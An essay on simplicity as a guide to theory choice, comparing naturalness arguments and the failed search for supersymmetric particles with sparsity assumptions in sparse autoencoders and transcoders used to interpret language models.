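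The philosopher Porter Williams has defended a broader idea, the autonomy of scales, which holds that low-energy physics should not depend sensitively on the details of physics at much higher energies. A chemist, for example, can ignore quarks. Physicists use this independence in effective field theories, which describe what happens below some energy and absorb the effects of everything above it into a few constants. In these theories, heavy particles generally have little influence on low-energy measurements, a result known as decoupling. The mass of the Higgs boson is an exception, because corrections to it grow with the square of the highest energy at which one trusts the theory.

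Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice turned naturalness into a number in 1988. For an observable O and a parameter p, the number is

Δ = |d ln O / d ln p|,

which is roughly the percentage change in O when p changes by one per cent. If a theory has several parameters, one takes the largest value. Barbieri and Giudice applied the measure to the mass of the Z boson in supersymmetric theories and accepted values up to 10. Grinbaum (2018), in *Which fine-tuning arguments are fine?*, considers this limit arbitrary, since it came from their subjective belief that natural discrepancies stay within a factor of ten.

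### One theory, two numbers

Suppose a theory gives the square of a mass as a difference, m² = a − b, with a = 1 and b = 0.9999. Then m² is 0.0001, and

Δ = a / (a − b) = 1 / 0.0001 = 10,000.

Raising a by one part in 10,000 doubles m², so the theory is very finely tuned by Barbieri and Giudice's standard. If the basic parameter is instead the difference D = a − b, the mass is the same, but Δ is only 1, because m² = D and a one per cent change in D changes m² by one per cent.

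Choosing between them would require a deeper theory. If some mechanism at high energies sets a and b separately, it is a striking coincidence that they are nearly equal, but there is no coincidence if the mechanism sets only their difference.

Profumo finds the same ambiguity in a proposal about dark matter. The dark-matter particle has a slightly heavier companion, and the two destroyed one another in the early universe until only today's amount of dark matter was left. Δ is about 1.3 if one takes the fractional difference between their masses as a parameter, but about 48 if one uses the two masses themselves.

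Profumo concludes that the value of Δ depends on which parameter is used to describe a theory, but the form of the dependence does not. In a power law, O = xⁿ, Δ equals n whatever the value of x. In an exponential, O = e⁻ˣ, Δ equals x, so it depends on the measured value. A third class contains steeper dependences, such as resonances and near-cancellations. If we describe the first two cases with a new parameter y, where x = y², both values of Δ double, but the first is still a power law and the second is still an exponential. Among the dark-matter candidates that Profumo compares, power laws have Δ up to about 5, single exponentials about 15 to 50, and the steepest cases more than 1,000. Both particles and black holes formed in the early universe appear in all three classes. He rejects the common verdict that such black holes are a finely tuned explanation of dark matter, because the degree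 of tuning depends on how they formed.

On this view, a large Δ means that measuring the observable fixes the parameter precisely, not that the parameter's value was improbable. For example, the abundance of axions, another candidate for dark matter, depends on an angle set in the early universe, and Δ is about 2 whether that angle is near 1 or near 0.003. If all angles were equally likely, the chance of one as small as 0.003 would be about one in a thousand, but Δ doesn't reflect that. However, nobody can observe other universes to find out how likely each angle was.

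Profumo's result holds only if one restricts the permitted changes of description. He requires a change to be smooth and reversible, and a small percentage change in an old parameter must produce a finite, non-zero percentage change in the new one. He excludes the mass difference because the ratio of these percentage changes becomes infinite when the two masses are equal. However, the masses are not exactly equal in the theories that fit the data. In the example with a and b, the ratio is 10,000, which is large but finite. Taken literally, the rule permits the switch to D, which turns a near-cancellation into the simplest possible power law. As a secondary test, Profumo asks whether the theory specifies a parameter independently, but he concedes that the answer can vary with the theory that holds at higher energies. So the class of a theory is more stable than its Δ, but it still depends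 on an assumption about which quantities are basic.

### Why physicists expected superpartners

The Higgs boson has the same problem as the example with a and b, on a far larger scale. The main correction to its squared mass comes from the top quark, the heaviest known particle. Grinbaum gives the usual estimate,

δm² ≈ −(3λ² / 8π²) Λ²,

where λ, which is close to 1, is the strength of the top quark's interaction with the Higgs field, and Λ is the energy at which new physics takes over from the Standard Model. If nothing new appears until gravity becomes strong, at around 10¹⁹ GeV, the correction is about 4 × 10³⁶ in units of GeV squared. The square of the measured mass, 125 GeV, is about 16,000. The initial value in the equations would have to cancel the correction to more than thirty digits.

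By Grinbaum's formula, a Higgs boson of 125 GeV needs no delicate cancellation if new physics appears at an energy Λ below about 375 GeV. Allowing a cancellation to one part in a hundred raises this limit tenfold, to 3,750 GeV, because the required precision grows with the square of Λ.

Arguments of this type had worked before. The charged pion is slightly heavier than the neutral one because of its electromagnetic interactions. The calculated difference in their squared masses also grows with the square of the energy up to which one trusts the theory, and it would exceed the measured difference if the simple theory of pions held beyond about 0.85 GeV. A new particle, the rho meson, appears just below that limit, at 0.77 GeV. Profumo also lists the charm quark, whose approximate mass physicists inferred before experimenters discovered it in 1974. He credits these successes to reasoning about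 symmetry and sensitivity rather than to using Δ as a measure of plausibility.

Supersymmetry would reduce the quantum corrections to the Higgs boson's mass, much as the positron does for the electron's mass. The top quark and its superpartner, the stop, contribute corrections of opposite sign to the square of the Higgs mass, and these would cancel if the two particles had the same mass. Since the stop has to be heavier, part of the correction remains, and it grows with the square of the stop's mass. A very heavy stop would therefore require the fine adjustment that supersymmetry was meant to avoid.

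Naturalness thus gave physicists an upper limit on the masses of superpartners. With Δ no higher than 10, Barbieri and Giudice expected superpartners that do not interact through the strong force to have masses of 100 to 200 GeV, while those that do could be heavier than 1,000 GeV. Both ranges were within reach of the Large Hadron Collider. D'Onofrio and Moortgat (2023) explain in their review for the Particle Data Group, *Supersymmetry, Part II (Experiment)*, that supersymmetry itself does not require such light superpartners. Physicists expected them mainly because of the Higgs mass.

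Supersymmetry had two other attractions, but neither gave such a definite range of masses to search. With superpartners, the strengths of the three forces meet at about 10¹⁶ GeV, and making the superpartners much heavier changes this only slightly. The lightest superpartner could also make up dark matter, even at masses beyond the reach of any present collider.

### What the searches have found

In many supersymmetric theories, colliding protons produce superpartners in pairs. Each one decays, often in several steps, until the only superpartner left is the lightest kind, which escapes the detector unseen. The protons have almost no sideways momentum before they collide, so the sideways momentum of all the products should add up to zero. A large imbalance among the detected particles suggests that something invisible escaped.

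*Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (2025) reviews the searches at CMS, one of the collider's two large general-purpose detectors. Early searches looked for this imbalance together with electrons, muons, photons or jets (narrow sprays of particles). As the collision energy rose and data accumulated, physicists added searches for particular superpartners, such as the stop, and for particles that travel some distance before decaying.

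None of these searches has found convincing evidence of a superpartner. A 2025 review article by Hyun Min Lee, which the physics blog Dispatches from Turtle Island (2025) quotes, gives these approximate lower limits on their masses:

- 2,400 GeV for gluinos, the partners of gluons
- 1,800 GeV for squarks, the partners of quarks
- 1,250 GeV for stops.

King (2025), in *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models*, gives a lower figure of around 1,000 GeV for stops, and about 850 GeV for charginos and neutralinos, the partners of the Higgs, W and Z bosons and the photon. These figures are several times the mass at which Barbieri and Giudice expected to find such particles.

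These limits apply under favourable assumptions. Experimenters usually calculate them for a simplified model in which a few new particles always decay in the same way. Takahashi (2026), in *Supersymmetric model assumptions*, warns that such limits need to be treated with "extreme care", because the particles may decay in other ways in realistic theories. The limits are also much weaker if a superpartner is only slightly heavier than the invisible particle it decays into, because the decay then leaves little energy for detectable particles. Even so, the range of unexplored masses keeps shrinking. The Particle Data Group's *Highlights of the 2026 Edition of the Review of Particle Physics* (2026) lists 40 new papers on supersymmetry with 143 measurements, and notes "major exclusions".

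### Testing the version with few parameters

A limit on one superpartner is a weak test of a theory with over a hundred parameters, because physicists can usually adjust the parameters to satisfy the limit. They therefore concentrated on a constrained version of the minimal supersymmetric extension, which assumes that many of the parameters are equal at very high energies. It adds only four numbers and a sign. Two are masses, one shared by the partners of matter particles and the other by the partners of force carriers. The third is a common strength for certain three-particle interactions, and the fourth is the ratio between the background values of the two Higgs fields. The sign is that of a mass parameter for the Higgs fields. Bechtle, Camargo-Molina and colleagues write in *Killing the cMSSM softly* (2015) that finding or excluding this theory had occupied most researchers on supersymmetry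 for 25 years.

Bechtle and colleagues compared 850 million choices of these parameters with measurements of the Higgs boson, dark matter, rare decays and other quantities, and with the collider's failure to find superpartners. To test whether the best-fitting choice matched the measurements well enough, they assumed it was true, generated about a thousand simulated sets of measurements with realistic errors, and repeated the fit for each set. The p-value is the share of simulated sets that fitted at least as badly as the real measurements. It was 4.9 per cent for their main selection of measurements and below 10 per cent for the other selections they preferred, so they excluded the theory at 90 per cent confidence. *How alive is constrained SUSY really?* (2014), which used the same fitting program, had reported an exclusion at more than 95 per cent confidence.

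But the exclusion depended mostly on one measurement. The magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, appeared at the time to be stronger than the Standard Model predicted. Light superpartners could have explained the excess, but the collider results required heavy ones. When Bechtle and colleagues left out the muon measurement, the p-value rose from 4.9 to 51 per cent. *Constrained MSSM favoring new territories* (2012) had already traced the poor fit to the same measurement.

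The disagreement over the muon has since disappeared. Dispatches from Turtle Island's *SUSY Excluded Up To TeV Scale* (2026) reports that the muon's measured magnetism agrees closely with the Standard Model's prediction. Heavy superpartners are compatible with this result because they hardly affect the muon's magnetism. The main reason for the 2015 exclusion is therefore gone, but finding out how well the theory does today would require a new fit that includes more than ten years of further searches.

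The constrained theory has lost much of its appeal, though it may not have been ruled out. In the 2015 fit, the superpartners that interact through the strong force were heavier than 1,500 GeV, and masses above 10,000 GeV were also acceptable. With partners this heavy, the theory predicts nearly the same results for existing experiments as the Standard Model with dark matter added. Bechtle and colleagues had also found in earlier fits that the data pushed the theory into a region with large fine-tuning.

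Physicists have responded partly by relaxing the standard. Barbieri and Giudice's limit of 10 for Δ had become 20 by the late 1990s, and Cao's talk *Status of SUSY* (2026) gives 300 as the acceptable limit today. Since the permitted masses grow with the square root of Δ, raising the limit from 10 to 300 allows superpartners about five and a half times as heavy. Cao puts Δ for the minimal supersymmetric extension at about 10,000, which exceeds even the relaxed limit, and therefore concludes that naturalness counts against the extension.

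### When naturalness and simplicity conflict

Naturalness favoured a theory that is, by the usual counts, more complicated than the Standard Model. The minimal supersymmetric extension adds about a hundred parameters and was meant to avoid the need for one delicate cancellation. A physicist who wanted as few parameters as possible would have had little reason to leave the Standard Model.

Grinbaum describes naturalness and simplicity as "frequent rivals". Experiments ruled out possibilities until every remaining simple theory beyond the Standard Model needed significant fine-tuning. Theorists built more complicated theories to reduce the fine-tuning, but these were often as finely tuned as the simple ones. In a talk, Cao finds the minimal extension unnatural and likewise turns to a larger supersymmetric theory with additional fields and another symmetry.

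Naturalness could still count as a kind of simplicity if an unexplained coincidence is a form of complexity. Branahl takes roughly this view. He thinks two versions of naturalness resemble idealized simplicity, because they require a world simpler than the one we observe, and he connects 't Hooft's version to simplicity through symmetry. This use of "simplicity" is defensible, but it covers both having few parameters and having few coincidences, and in this case those two criteria favored different theories.

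The meaning of naturalness has also changed, which fits Branahl's complaint about aesthetic criteria better than most of his own examples do. Grinbaum traces the change from 't Hooft's symmetry criterion to a demand for stability, and then to Barbieri and Giudice's number. In 1994 Greg Anderson and Diego Castaño noticed that Δ can be large even when nothing needs careful adjustment. If O = x⁵⁰, Δ is 50 for every value of x, so no value needs more careful adjustment than another. They corrected for this by dividing Δ by its average over a range of parameter values, which gives 1 here. In less uniform cases, the result depends on the range chosen. Other physicists began to treat 1/Δ as the rough probability of an accidental cancellation, and after 2000 many used it to compare theories that had little in common. Grinbaum argues that such comparisons can influence what physicists work on but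 are not evidence of which theory is true.

He also points out that close agreements between numbers can have different causes. The Moon and the Sun appear the same size from Earth to within 2.5 per cent by coincidence. Dividing 987,654,321 by 123,456,789 gives 8 to within one part in 100 million, and number theory explains why. The closeness of an agreement doesn't show whether there is an explanation to find.

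### Did simplicity mislead the field?

Hossenfelder blames the lack of progress on a reliance on beauty, but she accepts Occam's razor as good practice for choosing between theories. In Nautilus she objects to the demands that laws be simple in absolute terms and that pure numbers in a theory be close to one. Nobody can say how far from one is too far, which she takes as a sign that the only thing wrong with an unnatural theory is its lack of beauty. She also argues, with Profumo's endorsement, that calling a parameter's value improbable requires a probability distribution over its possible values. Nobody has one, and inventing one brings back the arbitrariness that naturalness was meant to remove.

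Branahl makes a similar case against supersymmetry. Theorists used a single symmetry to derive a candidate for dark matter, an energy at which the three forces have equal strength, and a stable Higgs mass. He suspects that this elegance encouraged uncritical attachment to the theory. Its early promise was never strong evidence, because its many parameters allowed so many possible successes. He now regards the theory as "probably falsified".

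That verdict depends on where one expected the superpartners to be. Suppose that a physicist initially thought supersymmetry had an even chance of being true. Suppose also that, if it were true, the collider had an 80 per cent chance of finding a superpartner by now. After the null results, the probability of supersymmetry falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17 per cent.

If the collider had only a 10 per cent chance of finding a superpartner, a null result lowers the probability of supersymmetry from 50 to about 47 per cent. A higher chance of detection is reasonable only for someone who accepted the argument from naturalness. The null results therefore count heavily against natural supersymmetry but much less against supersymmetry in general. This also weakens the charge against simplicity, because the elegance of a single symmetry gave no reason to expect superpartners at this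 collider.

Naturalness can be defended as more than a matter of taste. Profumo agrees with Hossenfelder about probabilities but thinks she discards too much. For the Higgs boson, the expectation of new physics rested on decoupling, a general feature of effective field theories that needs no probability distribution. On Williams's account, the null results challenge that expectation empirically and don't just disappoint people with certain preferences. I think this defence is compatible with the failed prediction, because physicists can have good grounds for an expectation that turns out to be wrong.

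Physicists also apply naturalness more widely than its grounds support. They often cite the energy of empty space as its worst failure, because simple estimates exceed the observed value by up to 120 orders of magnitude. Profumo argues that decoupling provides no support in this case, since the calculation would have to include gravity at energies where physicists have no reliable theory. He also notes that many particle physicists spoke of a crisis after the null results. He infers that they had trusted naturalness more than its grounds allowed, because losing a reasonable expectation should lead to ordinary revision.

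Another reply is that a reason to work on a theory need not be a reason to believe it. In *Scientific Promise*, Fischer (2026) explains why science needs this distinction between pursuing and accepting a theory. A new theory usually has less support than an established one, so if scientists worked only on the best-supported theories, they would never develop a rival. Copernicus had no complete alternative to Ptolemy's system, but he judged that working on a fundamentally different approach was more likely to be fruitful than continuing to repair the old one.

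By this standard, searching for superpartners was sensible. Naturalness suggested that they were within reach of a collider that physicists also wanted for finding the Higgs boson, and the positron provided a precedent for the mechanism. But a good reason to look in one place does not imply that the particles must be there. Physicists could therefore reasonably keep supersymmetry as a possibility after the searches passed Barbieri and Giudice's mass limits, even though the two had presented those limits as an objective way to test or even disprove supersymmetry at low energies. Physicists did, however, need new reasons to expect a discovery soon.

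Fischer accepts that a theory's past record can inform the decision whether to continue with it, and physicists do seem to have changed course. King reports that they are now suspicious of the old arguments from naturalness. Many work instead on theories that are complicated, narrow or ad hoc, if these take a new approach or are easy to test with existing equipment. King considers this rational because physicists will not have a higher-energy collider for decades.

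The null results may also reflect the limited reach of colliders, as Branahl concedes. According to King, a planned upgrade of the Large Hadron Collider should extend the limits on stops, charginos and neutralinos beyond 1,500 GeV. A proposed 90-kilometre collider could reach 100,000 GeV, but not before the mid-2070s, and no widely accepted argument implies that new particles must appear even at that energy. Superpartners could exist but be too heavy for any of these machines to produce. The null results therefore don't rule out supersymmetry, but they do count against naturalness as a guide to where new particles are, because naturalness was the reason for expecting them at energies that the Large Hadron Collider has now explored.

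Frank Wilczek, who reviewed Hossenfelder's book for Physics Today, complains of "premature burials". He attributes the slow progress largely to the success of the Standard Model, which is hard to improve on. He also points out that symmetry helped physicists discover it.

To show that a preference for simple or natural theories caused the lack of progress, one would have to find physicists who used other criteria and did better. Branahl himself reports that minimal models, which add few particles at the expense of elegant principles, have no empirical support either. The searches King describes, which look for light, weakly interacting particles instead of heavy ones, have also found no sign of new physics so far. The null results therefore cannot show that simplicity was to blame.

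## Sparsity: explaining each input with few active features

Unlike physicists, interpretability researchers can check a simple explanation against a known right answer in artificial cases. They generate activations from features they chose and see whether the simplest description recovers those features. In several such tests of sparsity, the sparser description was wrong.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

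The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild another network's activity from few active features. Researchers run a language model on a large body of text and record the activations at one layer. Each token (a word or part of a word) gives a list of numbers, h. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns h into a much longer list z, with one entry for each feature in the dictionary:

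z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc).

Each row of the matrix W_enc measures how strongly h points in one direction, b_enc shifts these measurements, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. After training, most entries of z are zero. The second half, the decoder, adds up the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its strength:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The columns of W_dec are the feature directions, b_dec is a constant offset, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. In an example from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), the active features for the token "Canada" might stand for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun".

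The dictionaries are large. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 features for a layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B that has 2,304 activations. On an average token, 80 to 320 of these features were active.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …).

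The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the feature strengths, weighted by λ. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would lower this penalty without changing the reconstruction, so the standard method fixes the length of each direction at one.

Researchers ultimately want to keep L0, the number of active features, low. But L0 rises by 1 as soon as a feature becomes active and is flat everywhere else, so it gives gradient-based training no slope to follow. The L1 penalty has a slope, but it makes features look weaker than they are. For example, if one feature with a true strength of 1 accounts for the whole activation, minimising (1 − z)² + λz gives it a strength of z = 1 − λ/2.

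Newer designs control L0 more directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps the K largest entries of z for each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a whole batch of tokens, so one token can have more active features than another. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets anything below it to zero. The aim is still to keep few features active, since L1 was a stand-in for L0 from the start. This is a much smaller change than physicists' move from counting particles to counting principles.

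### Why sparsity might find the right features

Suppose a layer has two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only one is active at a time. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives the pair (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). If strengths can be negative, both pairs reconstruct every activation exactly, so reconstruction error doesn't distinguish them, but sparsity does. The activation (1, 0) requires one true feature with strength 1, or both rotated features with strength 0.71 each. L0 is therefore 1 for the true pair and 2 for the rotated pair, and the L1 penalties are 1 and 1.41.

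If the two features always occur together, the same calculation gives the wrong answer. Reconstructing the activation (1, 1) from the two true features has an L1 penalty of 2, while using the single direction (0.71, 0.71) has a penalty of only 1.41. So sparsity identifies the true features only under an assumption about how often they occur together.

Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which the sparsest description is the right one. A theorem that David Donoho and Michael Elad published in 2003 uses the cosine similarity of two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Let μ be the largest cosine similarity, ignoring signs, between any two directions in the dictionary. A description that rebuilds the activation exactly with fewer than

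½(1 + 1/μ)

active features is then the only one that sparse. For three directions at 120 degrees in a plane, μ is ½ and the limit is 1.5, so the guarantee covers one active feature but not two. More dimensions help less than one might hope. However one arranges 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions, μ is at least 0.098, and the guarantee stops at five active features. Later results allow more, though under further conditions.

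The theorem also assumes a known dictionary. A sparse autoencoder has to learn the directions and the strengths at the same time, which creates many local optima, solutions that no small change improves. Some theorems guarantee recovery of an unknown dictionary, but one that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite covers dictionaries with as many directions as the space has dimensions, and the dictionary for Gemma has 32 times as many. Nobody knows how many features a real language model has, and nobody has charted how they occur together. The encoder also estimates all the strengths in a single step instead of searching for the sparsest description. Some concepts may not be single directions, as in GPT-2, where the days of the week form a circle.

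*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) requires few active features per input for a more modest reason: people cannot use an explanation with a thousand terms, even if each term has a clear meaning. The paper keeps this requirement separate from its requirements about whether features match concepts. On this account, sparsity makes an explanation usable but is not evidence that it is true. Van Fraassen held a similar view of simplicity in physics.

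### Splitting, absorption and the wrong L0

A larger dictionary often divides what a smaller one treats as a single feature, which researchers call feature splitting. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, recall an early example in which one feature responded to base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary it became three features, for letters, for digits and for encoded text. All four features describe something real about the text, so splitting isn't an error in itself, but sparsity gives no reason to stop. A narrow active feature counts the same as a broad one, and sparsity doesn't penalize a larger dictionary, which is why some researchers would replace it with description length.

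Feature absorption is a more serious problem. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the autoencoder can add the "starts with L" direction to the "lion" feature and leave the general feature inactive. This reconstructs the activation just as well with one fewer active feature. The general feature then has an exception that isn't apparent from its label, and a researcher who looks only at texts where the feature is active will miss it.

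*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) looked for such gaps by having a language model write new texts that resembled those on which a feature was active, then checking whether the feature responded to them. It examined 1,347 features with high interpretability scores from a dictionary of a million. Only 82 of these, about 6 per cent, responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. Human judges, who did not know which texts had failed to activate the feature, rated 79 per cent of those texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of genuine examples, so the gaps are real. These results leave out most of the dictionary, because the method cannot test very rare features or those that need a long context. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew.

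Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that the choice of L0 can corrupt a dictionary. Their smallest experiment has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, with two active on average, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature tends to occur together with each of the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with L0 set to 2 learned all five features perfectly. They then started another autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it with L0 set to 1.8. The directions of the other four features each acquired a component of the first. When the first feature instead tended to be absent if the others were present, their directions acquired a negative component of it. In a language model, this could give a feature for French poetry a negative component of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely appear together.

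A larger experiment, with 50 features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11, shows why this happens. With L0 set to 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, while one built from the true features had an error of 4.88. When eleven features are present but only five may be active, mixed features lose less information than pure ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when L0 is below its true value, the correct dictionary is not a local optimum, so training moves away from it wherever it starts. Setting L0 too low affected every feature, while setting it too high, at 18, mixed some features but left many correct. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training produced the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 did not fully recover them.

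This result undermines the usual way of comparing autoencoders. Researchers plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower error at a given L0, assuming that a better score on simplicity and fit is a sign of the right features. In this experiment, they would have rejected the true features whenever L0 was below 11, because those features gave a higher reconstruction error.

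Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average cosine similarity between feature directions, which rises when features share components they should not have. In two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of features were also best at detecting known concepts near that L0, in a benchmark of over 100 tasks. Many publicly available autoencoders have an L0 below 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their estimate is rough, because the similarity is nearly flat over a wide range above 200. There may be no single right value, since at an L0 of 750 some features seemed to be active too often and others too rarely. If 200 is about right, an accurate explanation of one token has about 200 terms, which is a lot to read, so a readable explanation would need a lower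 L0 than an accurate one.

An explanation with lower L0 uses fewer active features, but those features are not necessarily equally clear. Zhang and Wang measured how much of the total activation each feature contributes. In 17 of 18 combinations of autoencoder design and dictionary size for GPT-2, a few dominant features contributed a larger share when L0 was lower. Across all the autoencoders they examined, the dominant features were harder to interpret and more likely to have near-duplicates. They leave open whether a stronger sparsity constraint separates concepts or mainly suppresses the weaker features.

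Setting L0 correctly is not enough either. Korznikov and colleagues built a harder test, with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 features active at once. They gave each autoencoder the right dictionary size and the right L0. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about two thirds of the variation in the activations, but only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a close match in its dictionary. Two other designs did about as badly, but TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. Recovery is therefore possible with far more active features than the five for which Donoho and Elad's theorem can guarantee it here, but it depends on details of the training method. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three designs 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common features. All four still explained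 about 71 per cent of the variation. BatchTopK had succeeded in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment, where the features were perpendicular and there were fewer features than dimensions. The right L0 therefore helps least in superposition, the situation that sparse autoencoders are meant to deal with.

### Do the features belong to the network?

For a real language model there is no list of true features to compare with, but we can test whether two autoencoders find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that determines the initial weights. They then paired the features of the two dictionaries to maximize total similarity. A feature counted as shared if the encoder and the decoder gave the same pairing, with a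 cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. In Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42 per cent of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, 30 per cent were. After nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a dictionary still appeared in no other.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A single run therefore misses some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the many local optima of the loss, although they had expected these optima to share more features.

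Other results are more favourable. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training was robust to a change of seed, and earlier work on GPT-2 found that over 90 per cent of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose attribute part of the difference to that work's smaller dictionaries and L1 penalty. In their own tests, autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones, even at the same level of sparsity. This result is in tension with the artificial test, where TopK recovered the most true features. However, that test included no autoencoder with an L1 penalty.

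Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75 per cent of the time on average. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Removing the stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less than half as often, and more of them responded to fragments of words.

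The unstable features do not recur individually, but together they cover much the same region of activation space in each run. The directions used to describe that region differ between runs. Sparsity was supposed to remove this ambiguity between rotated descriptions, and it seems to have done so for the stable features but has not for the rest.

Another kind of test measures how well an autoencoder could score without finding any real features. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with some parts frozen at random values. In the version that did best, each feature direction could move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table compares this version's headline scores with those from full training.

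| Test | Full training | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from a feature's description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a known concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a subject but not others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These baselines are not fully random, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for a good deal of learning. With the directions frozen, the explained share of the variation fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts to about 0.6, so full training does achieve something. But a score of 0.90 for interpretability means little if features that stay close to random directions score 0.87. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method.

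In 2025, Heap and colleagues randomized the language model instead of the autoencoder, according to *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026). They trained sparse autoencoders on language models that still had their random initial weights and got interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. Such a model has learned nothing, but its activations still differ from word to word. A feature with a clear description may therefore reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned.

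McCann adds that an accurate description of a feature can fail to distinguish it from others. Among 722 features that experts had labelled by hand, 82 per cent shared their label with at least one other feature, and "plural nouns" applied to 101 of them, across 18 layers.

Leask and colleagues set a stricter standard than reproducibility. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature divides into smaller ones. To test for completeness, they moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, using eight dictionaries for GPT-2 with 768 to 98,304 features. Some of the moved features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Others duplicated existing features and made the reconstruction worse unless the old versions were removed. Some of these duplicates resembled several features of the smaller dictionary,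 as a feature for blue squares resembles both "blue" and "square". The larger dictionary had combined such features because one active feature is sparser than two.

To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* describes one such test, on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The second autoencoder split the "Einstein" feature into "scientist", "Germany", "famous person" and others. This shows that the direction can be described in smaller pieces, but not that GPT-2 builds it from them. The second autoencoder is also trained to give sparse descriptions, so its pieces are open to the same doubts as the original features. The evidence against uniqueness and completeness is stronger than the evidence against atomicity. Leask and colleagues conclude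 that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and advise researchers to pick whatever size suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical features exist.

### From describing activations to describing computation

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain, whereas a transcoder describes what the layer does by predicting its output from its input. Researchers can substitute the transcoder for the layer to trace how features in one part of the model affect features in another. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Circuit Tracing*, from the AI company Anthropic, replaces this kind of layer throughout an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to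 the outputs of several later layers.

Olah, who works at Anthropic, thinks researchers underestimated how much this changed. If an autoencoder's features are clear and account for the activations, they are a legitimate description of what the activations contain, even if another set would work equally well. A transcoder also has to get the mechanism right. In his absolute-value example, the false feature appeared only with both a repeated input and a sparsity penalty, and its strength depended on the product of the two.

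Olah also tried to remove the false feature by penalizing differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and that of the original layer. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original network, every output depends only on its own input, but in the transcoder with the false feature, changing any one of the first three inputs affected all three outputs. With the penalty, the false feature disappeared, although some of the true ones remained slightly distorted. He doubts that one should match the Jacobian exactly in a real model, since superposition would add small effects that no explanation should include.

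Participants in the discussion of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* suggest tests on unfamiliar inputs. These would catch some errors, but not a method that differs from the model's and always gives the same outputs. Anthropic acknowledges in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that some mechanisms it finds may be artifacts of the tools.

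### Better training, or a different purpose

Several of these faults in sparse autoencoders can be partly fixed. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, JumpReLU autoencoders settled near the true L0 over a wide range of penalties. Other researchers have made features more reproducible by tying them to examples in the data, by ordering them so that the first few give a rough reconstruction and later ones refine it, or by training on text that the model wrote. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, this dictionary explained almost as much of the variation as an ordinary one.

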